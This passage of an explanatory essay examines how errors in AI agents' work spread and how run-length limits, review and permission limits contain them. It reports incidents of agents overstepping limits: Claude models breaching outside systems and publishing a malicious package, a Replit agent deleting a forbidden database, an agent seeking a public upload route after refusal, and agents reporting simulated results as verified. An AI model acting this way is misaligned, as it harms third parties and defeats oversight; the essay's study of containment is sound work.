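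A further 50 cases were adapted from an existing set of longer tasks, and most contained several faulty memories. Selective repair succeeded in 68.0% of them, compared with 54.0% for the next best method, and the error returned in only 5.9% of the repaired cases. All these results come from a single run of each method on GPT-4o, an old model, so the exact percentages matter less than the trade-off between cost and lasting repair.

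Wang and colleagues say their method requires that someone has already found the faulty memory and that the agent's software recorded the links as the work happened. If links are missing, the trace will leave out affected work. The method also cannot undo an irreversible effect outside the agent's own records. If a step used a tool that changed something outside those records, such as a hotel booking, the software can safely redo the step only if the tool offers a reset, an action that offsets the original change, or a way to repeat the request without duplicating its effect.

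Few agent systems are likely to meet these conditions yet. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. It calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds more research on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it.

### Recorded, unrecorded and external dependence

Whether people can repair dependent work depends largely on how it is connected to the error. Some dependences are recorded in a system that people can search. When one program imports another, for example, the import is written in its code. Many companies also keep data lineage, a record of which tables and reports draw on which data. Other dependences are unrecorded, as when a manager acts on a figure or an agent copies faulty code into another program. External effects, such as the email to customers, are a third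 kind, whether or not the company has a record of them.

The retailer's error led to all three. The table adds an invented case in which another agent copied the faulty currency code into a refund program.

| Dependent work | Kind of dependence | How to find it | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales report | Recorded | Data lineage | Run it again with the corrected totals |
| Discount service | Recorded | Data lineage or its code | Recalculate who qualifies |
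| Refund program | Unrecorded | Search for similar code | Correct the copy and recalculate the refunds |
| Manager's order for more stock | Unrecorded | Ask people who read the report | Reconsider the order |
| Email to customers | External | List of recipients | Apologise and compensate |

Tracing works best for dependencies that are recorded, though the records have gaps. npm's list, for example, leaves out private programs. Selective repair can keep work that has independent support and redo the rest, if the company still has the original data. The retailer still had it because each payment record contained the currency code.

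Copied code needs a different tool, because the copy has no link to the original. A search can find identical lines, and the background scans that Lopopolo's team uses can find some variations. But if an agent has written new code based on the same misunderstanding, someone has to know what the misunderstanding was before searching for it.

Companies can record more of this dependence by having agents log which files they read before writing code, and by printing a version number on every report so people can later tell which decisions used a wrong version. But they can't log everything people learn from each other. If the manager mentions the Canadian figures in a meeting and a colleague hires another salesperson because of them, there will probably be no record linking the new job to the retailer's program.

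For external effects, a record tells the company whom to contact but doesn't reverse anything.

### When late removal is affordable

Missing links do more damage the longer an error spreads, because a trace that stops at one also misses everything beyond it. In the growth model, let p be the share of links that the company has recorded, and suppose the missing ones are spread at random. The work that a trace can reach then grows at the rate p × b, while all the affected work grows at the rate b. On average,

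share of affected work that a trace finds = e^(pbt) / e^(bt) = e^(-(1-p)bt)

With b = 0.5 and 90% of links recorded, a trace run after four days finds about 82% of the affected work, but one run after two weeks finds only half. By then the error has reached about 1,100 pieces of work. The company would repair about 545 of them, and the other 550 or so would keep spreading the error. With 99% of links recorded, the trace would still find 93% after two weeks.

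In the earlier example, making repair 60 times faster would extend the period in which removing the error is worthwhile by only about eight days. Each affected piece took an hour to check and repair, and living with the error added 40 hours of work, so removal stopped being worthwhile after 7.4 days. If tracing and automatic repair cut the work to one minute per piece, with no links missing, removal would be worthwhile up to 2,400 pieces, which the error reaches after 15.6 days.

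Dependent work builds up much more slowly if new work attaches only to the original piece. At the same rate, it would take 78 days to reach 40 pieces and about 13 years to reach 2,400. With good records, the company could then remove almost any error whenever it found it. Late removal therefore depends partly on how often errors travel down long chains, which is not yet clear from the evidence.

Whether an error can be removed also depends on what redoing the work involves. Computers can recalculate a thousand reports from corrected data overnight, so Lopopolo's claim that corrections take little effort can hold even when many reports depend on the error. The clumsy designs that worry Zechner are harder to fix. Programming tools can list all 200 places that use a badly designed function, but someone has to rewrite each one. Agents can do much of that work cheaply, though they may add new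 errors.

Before merging a change, the retailer should ask what will use it. Late review does little harm if the new totals feed only reports that the retailer can rerun. If they also trigger emails or refunds, someone needs to check the totals before any are sent.

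## How long errors go unnoticed and how fast work builds on them

A team can tolerate removing an error late when little depends on it, so the dispute between Zechner and Lopopolo depends partly on how fast people find errors in agents' work and how fast other work builds on them. The growth model has used invented values for both rates. Public code repositories record when each line entered the shared code and when someone later changed it, so researchers can measure how quickly errors in agents' code are fixed. They know much less about how quickly other work comes to depend on that code.

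### Fixes to agents' code after the merge

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, July 2026) tracks the lines that agents and people added to 182 open-source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. For each line, the study's software replays later commits to find any that changed or deleted it, then classifies that commit by purpose, such as a bug fix, a new feature or a formatting change. If the retailer's repository had been in the study, the agent's faulty line would have counted as corrected on Friday, four days after the merge.

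Overall, agents' lines of code didn't clearly need more maintenance than people's. Later commits changed or deleted them at an estimated 11% higher rate, but the data are compatible with anything from a 15% lower rate to a 45% higher one. The difference also varied widely between projects.

However, changes to agents' lines were more often corrections. Bug fixes, security fixes and reverts together changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate than people's lines in the same repositories, with a plausible range of 5% to 112%. Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Corrections came fastest in the first few weeks for both groups. The gap between the groups opened early and then stayed about the same.

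These figures help estimate exposure time only for errors that someone eventually fixed. They also overstate the number of faulty lines, because a bug fix can change a line that was correct. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) show how large this problem can be, using 4,505 pull requests that agents had merged into popular open-source projects, mostly in the first half of 2025. Within 30 days, 22.9% were followed by a fix to at least one of the same files. The researchers then used an AI model, which they had checked against human judgements, to decide whether each fix repaired the agent's change. Only 4.5% of the pull requests had such a fix, or about one in five of those followed by any fix to the same files. Xia and Miller match single lines rather than whole files, so their figures probably contain fewer false matches, but they didn't check each match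 in this way.

With the stricter measure, the odds that a merged change would need a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people in the same repositories over the same period. Two different methods therefore give a gap of similar size.

A third study, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people in popular Python projects. Agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. This makes the higher error rate less certain. Extra fixes also don't necessarily mean extra errors, since developers may look harder at code they know an agent wrote.

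### What the fixes reveal about the detection rate

The share of code that receives a fix depends both on how much of it is faulty and on how quickly people find the faults. If q is the share of faulty lines, and people find and repair each fault at a constant rate d, then

share fixed after t days = q × (1 - e^(-dt))

Very different situations can produce the 4.0% that Xia and Miller found after 180 days. If 4.1% of agents' lines were faulty and d was 0.02, almost every fault had been repaired by then. If 10% were faulty and d was 0.0028, 60% of the faults were still there. We can't tell from the total number of fixes which is closer to the truth.

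The timing of the fixes gives a better idea of how long errors last. Half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted within 30 days came in the first week, for agents and people alike. If errors were fixed at a constant rate, d would be about 0.09 per day, and an error would last 11 days on average. That average includes repair time, because the data record when the fix arrived, not when someone noticed the error.

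If 0.09 is about right, people keep control in the growth model only while each affected piece gains less than one dependent every 11 days. The earlier examples assumed one every two days, which is much faster. Either those examples overstated how quickly dependents accumulate, or errors in most projects already spread faster than people remove them.

A single rate doesn't describe all errors, though. At 0.09 per day, 93% of errors would be gone within a month and hardly any would be left after two. Xia and Miller's slower but continuing corrections suggest that some errors are much harder to find. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also cite a study in which 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems that automatic code checkers can detect were still in the latest version of the project. A tool could have flagged these at any time, so the delay was in running the tool or acting on its warnings.

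Security flaws may be among the errors that take a long time to notice. Xia and Miller found that agents introduced 14% more security warnings per line of code than people did, and 51% more warnings rated serious. Yet security fixes changed agents' lines at a rate only 20% higher than people's, which the data can't distinguish from no difference. One explanation is that people find agents' security flaws more slowly because normal use never exposes them. But some of the warnings will be false alarms, and security fixes are too rare for a firm conclusion.

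In the repository records, the same agent that had made the original change opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' work, and people opened 27.4%. A person may have noticed the problem and asked the agent to fix it, so these figures don't show that agents noticed most of their own errors. Xia and Miller found that when agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a person's commit was a correction were about 9% higher in the following month.

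Reviewers would find errors sooner if they could tell which changes were likely to need fixing. When they were merged, the agents' pull requests that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the others. The clearest warning sign was the number of commits. Within a repository, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, so a change that took an agent many commits is worth reviewing again.

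### How much of agents' work people review

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the pull requests of 2,860 public repositories up to February 2026. Agents' pull requests merged several times faster than people's throughout, although the ratio shrank. The median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026 for agents, and from about five hours to eight for people.

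People also began to review more of the agents' work. In mid-2025, over half of agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the rate for people's own pull requests, which held steady at about 14%. In projects that skipped some reviews, people seem to have decided which changes to review based on risk. They left 69% of agents' test changes unreviewed, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

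The opposite happened at one software company studied by He and colleagues, where people reviewed a falling share of pull requests as AI use grew. That company wanted its engineers to merge more, whereas the volunteers who run most open-source projects have less reason to hurry. *Habituation at the Gate* also found that as individual reviewers gained experience, they approved more of agents' work, so more pull requests can receive a review even while each review becomes less demanding.

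Agarwal and colleagues warn that some of their trends reverse under other reasonable analyses. The clearest example is the trend in independent review of changes. The next table gives the average across projects for the whole period. Its top row is higher than the latest figures above because it includes the early months and gives small projects the same weight as large ones.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
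|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Someone independent reviewed 48% of people's changes. For agents' changes, the figure is 25% if the person who started the agent counts as the author and 66% if that person counts as a reviewer. The person who started the retailer's agent may well have known about the Canadian customers and could have caught the currency error, but would probably overlook a mistake in their own instructions.

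Projects that skip more reviews also seem to have more trouble with agents' code. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review, Xia and Miller found about 6% more maintenance of agents' lines relative to people's. This is limited evidence for review, because the measure counts all later changes, including new features, and the result is barely statistically significant. The six project characteristics they tested, including the amount of unreviewed work, together explained 6% of the variation between projects. Projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways.

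### Why time to merge is not review latency

Review latency begins when a change enters the shared code, so the time until a merge does not measure it. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reports that the time from the opening of an agent's pull request to a decision on it varied widely by agent. The median was under an hour for OpenAI's Codex, nine hours for Devin and 13 hours for GitHub Copilot.

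The retailer's automatic merge took minutes, but its review latency was 72 hours. Waiting for approval would have taken three days and eliminated that latency. A shorter time to merge can therefore accompany either more or less exposure to errors, depending on whether someone reviewed the change first.

The share of work merged without review is more useful for the argument, because it shows how many changes can have a review latency above zero, though not how long that latency is. For each unreviewed change, researchers would need to know when someone first read the code after the merge, if anyone did. Repositories record comments on merged code, but not when someone reads it without commenting. A company could ask its reviewers to mark each change they finish reviewing, even if they find nothing wrong.

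Even when people review a change before the merge, the record shows little about how closely they looked. Half of agents' pull requests in Agarwal and colleagues' sample received no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have studied it carefully or only glanced at the test results.

### How early errors enter an agent's run

Errors can also go unnoticed while an agent is still working. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on question-answering or programming tasks. Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, read each run in full and recorded where the error entered, whether anything in the run contradicted it and how the agents responded.

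Errors typically entered 18% of the way through a run and became visible after a further 67% of the run. If every step took the same time, a six-hour run would go wrong after about 65 minutes, and the agents would build on the error for another four hours.

In 68 of the runs (72%), the agents received evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. They acted on it in only seven runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. In one run, for example, an agent checking a list of nearby gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

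Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the faulty state, and only four removed part of it. The agents usually changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so they soon ran into it again. Restoring the agent to a point just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would probably have repeated it.

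These findings concern detection within a run. They show what happens when agents fail to correct their errors, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents detect them, because the sample contains only failed runs. If an agent had noticed its error and repaired it completely, the run would usually have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The researchers did find some runs in which agents repaired an early error and then failed because of a different one.

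The annotation adds some uncertainty. The researchers didn't measure how well the AI model's records agreed with those of human annotators following the same instructions. For 88 of the runs, they could compare the model's records with earlier human judgements of the decisive mistake, and the steps identified were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. When they differed by more, the model had usually chosen an earlier step, partly because its task was to find where the error began rather than the step that decided the outcome.

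These runs also don't show how errors spread to other people's work. In 92 of them, the agents changed nothing in a shared or outside system, so nobody else could have relied on the faulty state. The findings mainly show that an agent can build hours of its own work on an error before exposure time begins.

### Incidents with a known delay

Reports of real incidents seldom include how long an error went unnoticed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that a Replit user whose database an agent deleted in July 2025 learned of the deletion only after it was complete. The same year, Amazon's agent Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours while trying to fix a bug. Those 13 hours include the repair, and customers probably noticed the problem long before the outage ended.

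Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest run took place in April, but Anthropic did not start searching its records until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It had found all three cases by the next day. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

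In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which dated from January. The July search had covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a group that also had internet access. Anthropic came across that group in August while preparing records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

In one of the first three incidents, a Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then 15 systems had downloaded and run it, and the model used login details from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. Removing the package stopped new installations but couldn't undo the exposure of the login details. Anthropic informed the affected organisations and began working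 with those it had reached to repair the damage.

The table compares these delays with two attacks on software packages described earlier, which did not involve errors by agents.

| Event | Time until discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's package on PyPI, 2026 | About an hour | The registry's security systems removed it |
| Malicious npm packages, September 2025 | Hours | A security company scanned new packages |
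| Backdoor in xz, February 2024 | Almost five weeks | An engineer investigated slow logins |
| Earliest of the first three Claude incidents, April 2026 | About three months | Anthropic searched its records |
| Fourth Claude incident, January 2026 | About seven months | Anthropic found records its first search had missed |

Five cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and a table like this can't include errors that nobody has found. But these cases suggest that the delay depends mainly on whether anyone is looking. Evidence of the Claude incidents was in Anthropic's records for months, and one day of searching was enough to find three of them. A constant detection rate is a poor model here because the chance of discovery was close to zero until another company's announcement prompted a search, and then it rose sharply. For errors like these, a company would gain more from searching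 its records every week than from searching them faster.

### How soon other work depends on an agent's change

There is much less evidence about the dependence rate, the other half of the comparison. The PyPI incident gives one direct count, 15 systems in about an hour, but at least one was an automatic scanner that installs packages to test them. An ordinary function inside a company's code would gain dependents differently and probably much more slowly.

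The nearest substitute is data on links between pull requests. In *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix*, Khemissi, Chouchen and colleagues (2026) found that other changes later referred to only 4.2% of 33,596 pull requests by agents. People made 96% of these references, often with help from AI tools. In a sample of 125 references by people, 59% extended the agent's work or used it as background. In one project, a developer wrote tests and updated the documentation for code from an agent's previous pull request. The other 41% of references fixed, reverted or retired the agent's work.

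Agents made few references, usually very soon after the original pull request. Devin made 96% of its references within an hour, and Claude Code made 75%. Almost all of these pointed to the agent's own earlier work, and 68% of all agents' references corrected something. An agent that returns to its work within an hour is more likely to be finishing the same task than starting something new that depends on it.

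References reveal only a small part of dependence, because programmers who call a function rarely mention the pull request that introduced it. The team that connected the retailer's discount service to the new totals, for example, would have had no reason to mention it. The 4.2% therefore greatly underestimates the share of agents' changes that gain dependents. It also can't be turned into a rate, because Khemissi and colleagues report the timing only for the 88 references that agents made.

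A search found no study that measures how soon other people's code first uses a function or package that an agent wrote, although every public repository contains the data to do this. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) presents a test for coding agents that automatically maps all the functions in a project and the calls between them. In its 75 tasks, each round of work reuses about two functions from the existing project and two from the agent's earlier rounds. The designers built this reuse into the tasks, so the numbers don't measure the rate of dependence in ordinary projects, but researchers could use the same kind of map to measure it.

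Researchers would need to build the map for each day of a project's history. They could then record when an agent's function entered the shared code, when code from a different pull request first called it, and when those callers gained callers of their own. Suppose agents merge 1,000 functions, and 20 days later another 400 functions depend on them, directly or indirectly. The total has grown by 40%, so b is about 0.017 per day. If d is 0.09, as the timing of fixes suggests, the average error would affect only about 1.2 pieces of work before someone removed it, and limiting agents would help very little. If 9,000 functions had come to depend on them in those 20 days, b would be about 0.12, and errors would spread faster than people removed them.

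Researchers could also use the same map to answer the question without estimating either rate. For each fix that repaired an agent's change, they could count how many other functions depended on the faulty code when the fix arrived. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues have identified 203 agents' pull requests that needed such a fix. If most of these had no dependents, Lopopolo would be right that corrections take little effort, at least for errors that people find within a month. If a few had hundreds, finding those few sooner would matter more than the average.

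Such a count would still leave out dependence that calls between functions don't show, such as copied code, reports and managers' decisions.

### Time to revert and errors still hidden

Reverts are a limited measure of errors, although each one removes a particular change. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines were reverted at a 42% higher rate than people's, but reverts are so rare that the true rate for agents could be anywhere from 43% lower than people's to about three and a half times as high. Nachuma and Zibran decided against using reverts as a main measure because people also undo changes for reasons other than faults, such as a new design.

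The same search found no study of how long agents' changes last before someone reverts them. This should be easy to measure, because Git's standard revert message identifies the commit being reverted. But the result would cover only errors that people removed by reverting. As dependent work builds up, people are more likely to correct an error with a new change instead, so the data would often miss errors found late, and the average time to revert would understate how long errors go unnoticed.

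These records leave out errors that nobody has found yet. A company could estimate how many there are by having people review a random sample of old changes. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 changes that agents merged a week ago and find 50 errors, then check 1,000 from six months ago and find 30. If the agents made errors equally often at both times, people removed 40% of the errors over the 173 days between, a detection rate of about 0.003 per day. That is about one-thirtieth of the rate suggested by fixes in the first month. At that rate, people would stay in control only if each affected piece gained less than one dependent a year.

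The sample reviewers will miss some errors too. Two people who review the same changes separately can estimate how many. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15 and ten appear on both lists, the second reviewer has found half of the errors the first one found, and so probably about half of all the errors. That suggests a total of 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. This works only if the two tend to miss different errors, and two copies of the same AI model probably wouldn't. Agents have also improved quickly, so older changes may have contained more errors to begin with. That would make people seem slower at finding errors than they are.

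## Limits on how long an agent runs and what it can change

If some errors stay hidden for months, a company can't rely on finding them before other work depends on them. But it can restrict what an agent does before anyone reviews its work. A run-length limit controls how much the agent does between checks, and a blast-radius limit controls which systems, data and people a faulty action can affect.

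### What a run-length limit counts

The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits*, a guide to its software for testing agents, describes several ways to measure a run. The first four examples below come from the guide, and the last is hypothetical.

| What the limit counts | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 15 minutes | A faster agent does more in the same time |
| Working time, without waits for approval or a busy server | 10 minutes | It can miss background work, so a run may last much longer |
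| Steps, here responses by the model | 300 responses | Reading a file and deleting a database can each take one step |
| Cost of the model's computing | $2 | A cheap action can do great harm |
| Changes that others can see | 20 customer records | It ignores errors inside the agent's own branch |

The last count fits the argument about dependence best, because exposure time starts only when others can rely on a change. Merging a pull request or updating a customer record would count toward the limit, but editing 50 files in a branch wouldn't. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage servers, similarly limits changes per period, along with tool use and spending. It also hands a problem to a person if the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same object.

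When a test run reaches its limit in the Institute's software, the run ends and the unfinished work nearly always counts as incorrect. This is harmless in a test, but an agent that stops after correcting 900 of 2,000 customer records leaves the company's live data inconsistent. A limit on live work should therefore let the agent finish a small batch before it stops.

### Ten steps or fewer in deployed agents

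Many companies already keep runs short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, December 2025) found that 68% of deployed agents run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% for fewer than five. The figures come from 60 responses to a survey that ran from late July to late October 2025. One passage gives the 68% cutoff as "fewer than 10" steps, so the exact cutoff is uncertain.

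In interviews, developers said they limited the number of steps an agent could take because tasks were complex, agents' plans were unpredictable and users needed answers in time. Of the 20 systems the researchers studied closely, 16 followed a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. Only one agent could explore freely, and it worked in a sandbox with strict automated tests. Its team had accepted more autonomy in exchange for tighter limits on the damage the agent could do.

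Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their professional networks and warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for all agents. Agents have also improved since 2025. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a user whose agent started at 10 p.m., worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests to review.

### A long run in an isolated branch

If an agent works in an isolated branch for those seven hours, nobody else can build on its errors. Exposure time hasn't started yet, so a shorter run wouldn't reduce it.

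The agent can still build on its own errors. In the failed runs described earlier, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through. At that point a seven-hour run has more than five and a half hours left, while a one-hour run has 49 minutes.

A longer run also gives the reviewer more to read. Suppose an agent produces 200 lines per hour and a reviewer can read 400. A one-hour run needs half an hour of review, and a seven-hour run needs three and a half hours. A reviewer who has only an hour will skim the larger change, and after the merge, other work will start to depend on any errors the reviewer missed. Run length therefore affects the growth model indirectly, by making errors harder to catch.

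Splitting the work into several pull requests makes each one easier to read. But if the second builds on the first, rejecting the first may make the second unusable too.

The effect is more direct when an agent changes live systems. If a person checks the work only at the end, a change made in the first minute of a seven-hour run has a review latency of at least seven hours. A one-hour limit can reduce this to about an hour if the reviewer is ready when the agent stops.

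### Choosing the time between checks

In *Your parallel Agent limit*, Osmani (2026) sets the size of tasks and the number of agents to fit the time available for review. For a two-hour session with three agents, Osmani gives each agent a task whose output takes no more than 30 minutes to review. If a task is too large, Osmani divides it or runs fewer agents. In Osmani's experience, three well-reviewed agents produce more usable code than six that get half the attention.

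The interval can also come from a formula that weighs the cost of checking against the cost of redoing work. Let c be the cost of one check, measured in agent steps, and M the average number of steps between errors. If the agent checks every k steps, checking costs c/k per step. An error occurs in a stretch of k steps about k/M of the time and forces the agent to repeat all k of them, so redoing work costs about k/M per step. The total is lowest when

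k = √(c × M)

If a check takes as much work as nine steps and errors occur every 400 steps, the best interval between checks is 60 steps. For an agent that made errors a quarter as often, the best interval would be 120 steps, so making an agent four times as reliable only doubles how long it should run between checks. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives this rule from a model of agents and compares it with the Young–Daly formula, which gives an interval about 1.4 times as long because it assumes that an error destroys, on average, half the work between two checks.

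The rule works only if part of the effort of a check is fixed. If the effort is purely proportional to the amount of work checked, the agent should check in after every step. Most of the effort of reading code grows with its length, but a reviewer also spends time remembering what the task was and why the agent chose its approach. That fixed effort is a good reason not to interrupt constantly. The rule also assumes that checks catch the errors and that errors waste only the agent's work, so it suits a branch better than a live system.

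A fixed interval between checks may not suit every run. In an experiment in *Cadence* (2026), an AI model periodically inspected a programming agent's progress and gave it advice. The agent had solved 145 of 300 problems without help. Of the other 155, it solved 37 with advice every three steps and 22 with advice every 15. On the 145 it had already solved, more frequent advice made it do worse. A company could therefore check more often when an agent shows signs of trouble, such as repeating a failed command, and leave other runs alone.

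### Azevedo's formula for autonomy time

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a formula for how long a system of AI agents and reviewers can run before a person has to intervene:

autonomy time = (highest achievable quality - required quality - loss from complexity) / quality lost per unit of time

Quality here means the share of outputs that are correct. It may decline even if the agent's skills stay the same, for example because the tasks change. The loss from complexity accounts for unpredictable choices in the workflow, such as which tool an agent uses. In Azevedo's simulations, each random choice between two equally likely options adds about two percentage points to this loss.

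One example reconstructs a software team's workflow. The system can get 86% of its outputs right, the team requires 75%, and complexity subtracts 4.6 points, which leaves a margin of 6.4 points. If quality falls by 1.2 points per unit of time, the margin lasts about 5.3 units. Azevedo doesn't convert these units into hours or days. The result is sensitive to small changes, since with a requirement of 80% instead of 75%, the margin would last only about 1.2 units.

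A separate formula in the paper gives the share of outputs that needs review. Suppose an agent gets 55% of its outputs right, reviewers correct 65% of the errors in what they check, and the company requires 80% to be right. Reviewing everything would correct 65% of the 45% that are wrong, which adds 29.25 points. The company needs 25, so

share to review = 25 / 29.25 = about 85%

Even full review would raise quality to only about 84%, so a company that required 90% would need a better agent or better reviewers.

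Some of these results are better supported than others. The 85% figure follows by arithmetic if each output is either right or wrong and reviewers always correct the same share of errors. The paper's main proof is about how much information can pass through a system whose outputs are reviewed at random, not about this figure. The autonomy-time formula is an approximation that assumes quality declines steadily, and its complexity term holds only for small changes to a known workflow.

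In simulations, halving the rate of decline doubled the autonomy time, as the formula predicts. However, the formula overestimated the times by about 20%, so a predicted 5.3 units would be closer to 4.4. The simulator uses the same assumptions as the theory, and Azevedo says the results don't amount to a study of a working company.

The formula estimates when average quality becomes too low, not how many people have relied on an error by then, so it suits a service that handles similar requests every day better than it suits a single programming task. Its most useful lesson for setting run length is to measure the agent's work before reviewers correct it. At one stage of the reconstructed workflow, 62% of outputs were right before correction and 90% afterwards. Because the 90% includes the reviewers' corrections, a company that used it to justify longer runs would overestimate the agent's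 accuracy.

### Limits on what an agent can change

Shorter runs don't make harmful actions rarer. Suppose each step has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps as

1 - (1 - 0.001)^T

If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. Splitting 1,000 steps into ten runs of 100 leaves the overall chance at 63%, so the stops between runs help only if someone uses them to find errors. A limit on what the agent can change works even when nobody is watching.

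The most familiar limit is a set of permissions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* varies them according to where the agent is working. One such place is staging, a copy of the live system that engineers use for rehearsals.

| Agent's action | Development | Staging | Live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | Acts alone | Acts alone | Acts alone |
| Propose a change | Acts alone | Acts alone | Acts alone, but a person merges the change |
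| Make a change | Acts alone | Acts and notifies someone | Needs approval |

Each approval covers one exact action and expires, so an agent can't use permission to restart one server to restart another.

Companies can also isolate an agent. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends several layers, including a sandbox around the program, restrictions on its file and network access, and limits on requests and spending. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that an agent's potential for damage depends on what it is able to do, and that a warning in its instructions doesn't reduce that potential. Lemkin had forbidden Replit's agent to make changes, but it could still delete his database. Backups need protection too, since an agent that can reach both the database and its backup can destroy both.

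Isolation makes agents less useful. An agent without network access can't install a missing package or read online documentation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

Permissions also fail when they allow more than the task needs. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports software practitioners' accounts of agents that exceeded their task without breaking any access rule, and notes that agents look for another route after a refusal. At Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check blocked the attempt. A limit on sharing data outside the company would cover more routes than a ban on one website.

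In the growth model, a blast-radius limit can lower the maximum number of pieces an error can affect. At a detection rate of 0.25 and b = 0.5, reducing that maximum from 10,000 to 100 lowered the average number of affected pieces from 199 to 19. But restricting the agent's access doesn't achieve this if others can freely use its output. The retailer's agent could change only its branch, yet its error reached customers because the sales report and the discount service used the merged program. To limit that spread, the retailer would also have had to restrict which systems could read the new totals.

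### Five classes of reversibility

Some limits depend on the type of action. Waghmare and Sufi, whose recovery experiments showed how an undo can erase later work, also propose five classes of action, each with a default permission.

| Class | What recovery requires | Default permission | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: No effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act alone | Read a list of code changes |
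| R1: Restorable | A record of the earlier state that the agent's side can restore alone, before any outsider sees the change | Act, then notify someone | Save a commit in Git |
| R2: Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Create a database table |
| R3: Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Close a browser tab with an unsaved draft |
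| R4: Irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act alone | Send content to outsiders |

Their registry applies these classes to 536 tools that agents can use, including tools for files, databases and payments. It puts 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. A tool missing from the registry normally counts as R4.

The labels are still drafts. Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, and agreed with the registry on only 75. In 67 cases, Sufi rated a tool's changes as harder to reverse than the registry did. Many differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could undo it, and both depend on the company as well as the tool.

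Sorting actions this way should let an agent make harmless changes without approval, but it didn't reduce approval requests in a test on recorded runs. The researchers counted how often their gate would have required approval in 1,209 harmless runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model. The total was 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Both averaged about 1.6 requests per run.

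The registry may explain this, although the recorded runs used other tools. Only 31 of its 203 tools that change something are in R1, so a gate on R2 to R4 would still cover the other 172. Saving a copy before an edit can move the edit into R1, but in the test this removed only one request from the harmless runs.

The gate did better in runs with a planted attack. It would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 runs where the researchers could identify one, while the simpler rule would have stopped it in 18. The gate would have caught the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak of data the agent had already read. This supports considering the order of an agent's actions, but provides little evidence that having five classes helps.

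An action's class can also change after the agent has taken it. On Monday morning the merge was restorable, because the retailer could have reverted the faulty program before anyone used it. By Wednesday customers had read the email, and reverting the program could no longer restore the earlier state.

### Combining the two limits

Suppose the retailer wants an agent to rewrite its discount program and then correct the accounts of 2,000 Canadian customers. The agent can work on the rewrite for a long time because it can't change anything outside the code branch, but it needs to make the corrections in short runs because they change live customer data.

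| | Rewriting the program | Correcting accounts |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can change | Its own branch | The discount field in live accounts |
| When it must stop | After seven hours | After 50 accounts |
| What a person checks | Three pull requests, half an hour each | Ten of the 50 accounts, five minutes in total |
| Most damage before the check | A wasted night of computing | 50 wrong discounts, with the old values saved |

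The agent cannot send emails or issue refunds in either run, and the discount service ignores each batch until someone has approved it. Without that rule, a customer could use a wrong discount before anyone had checked it.

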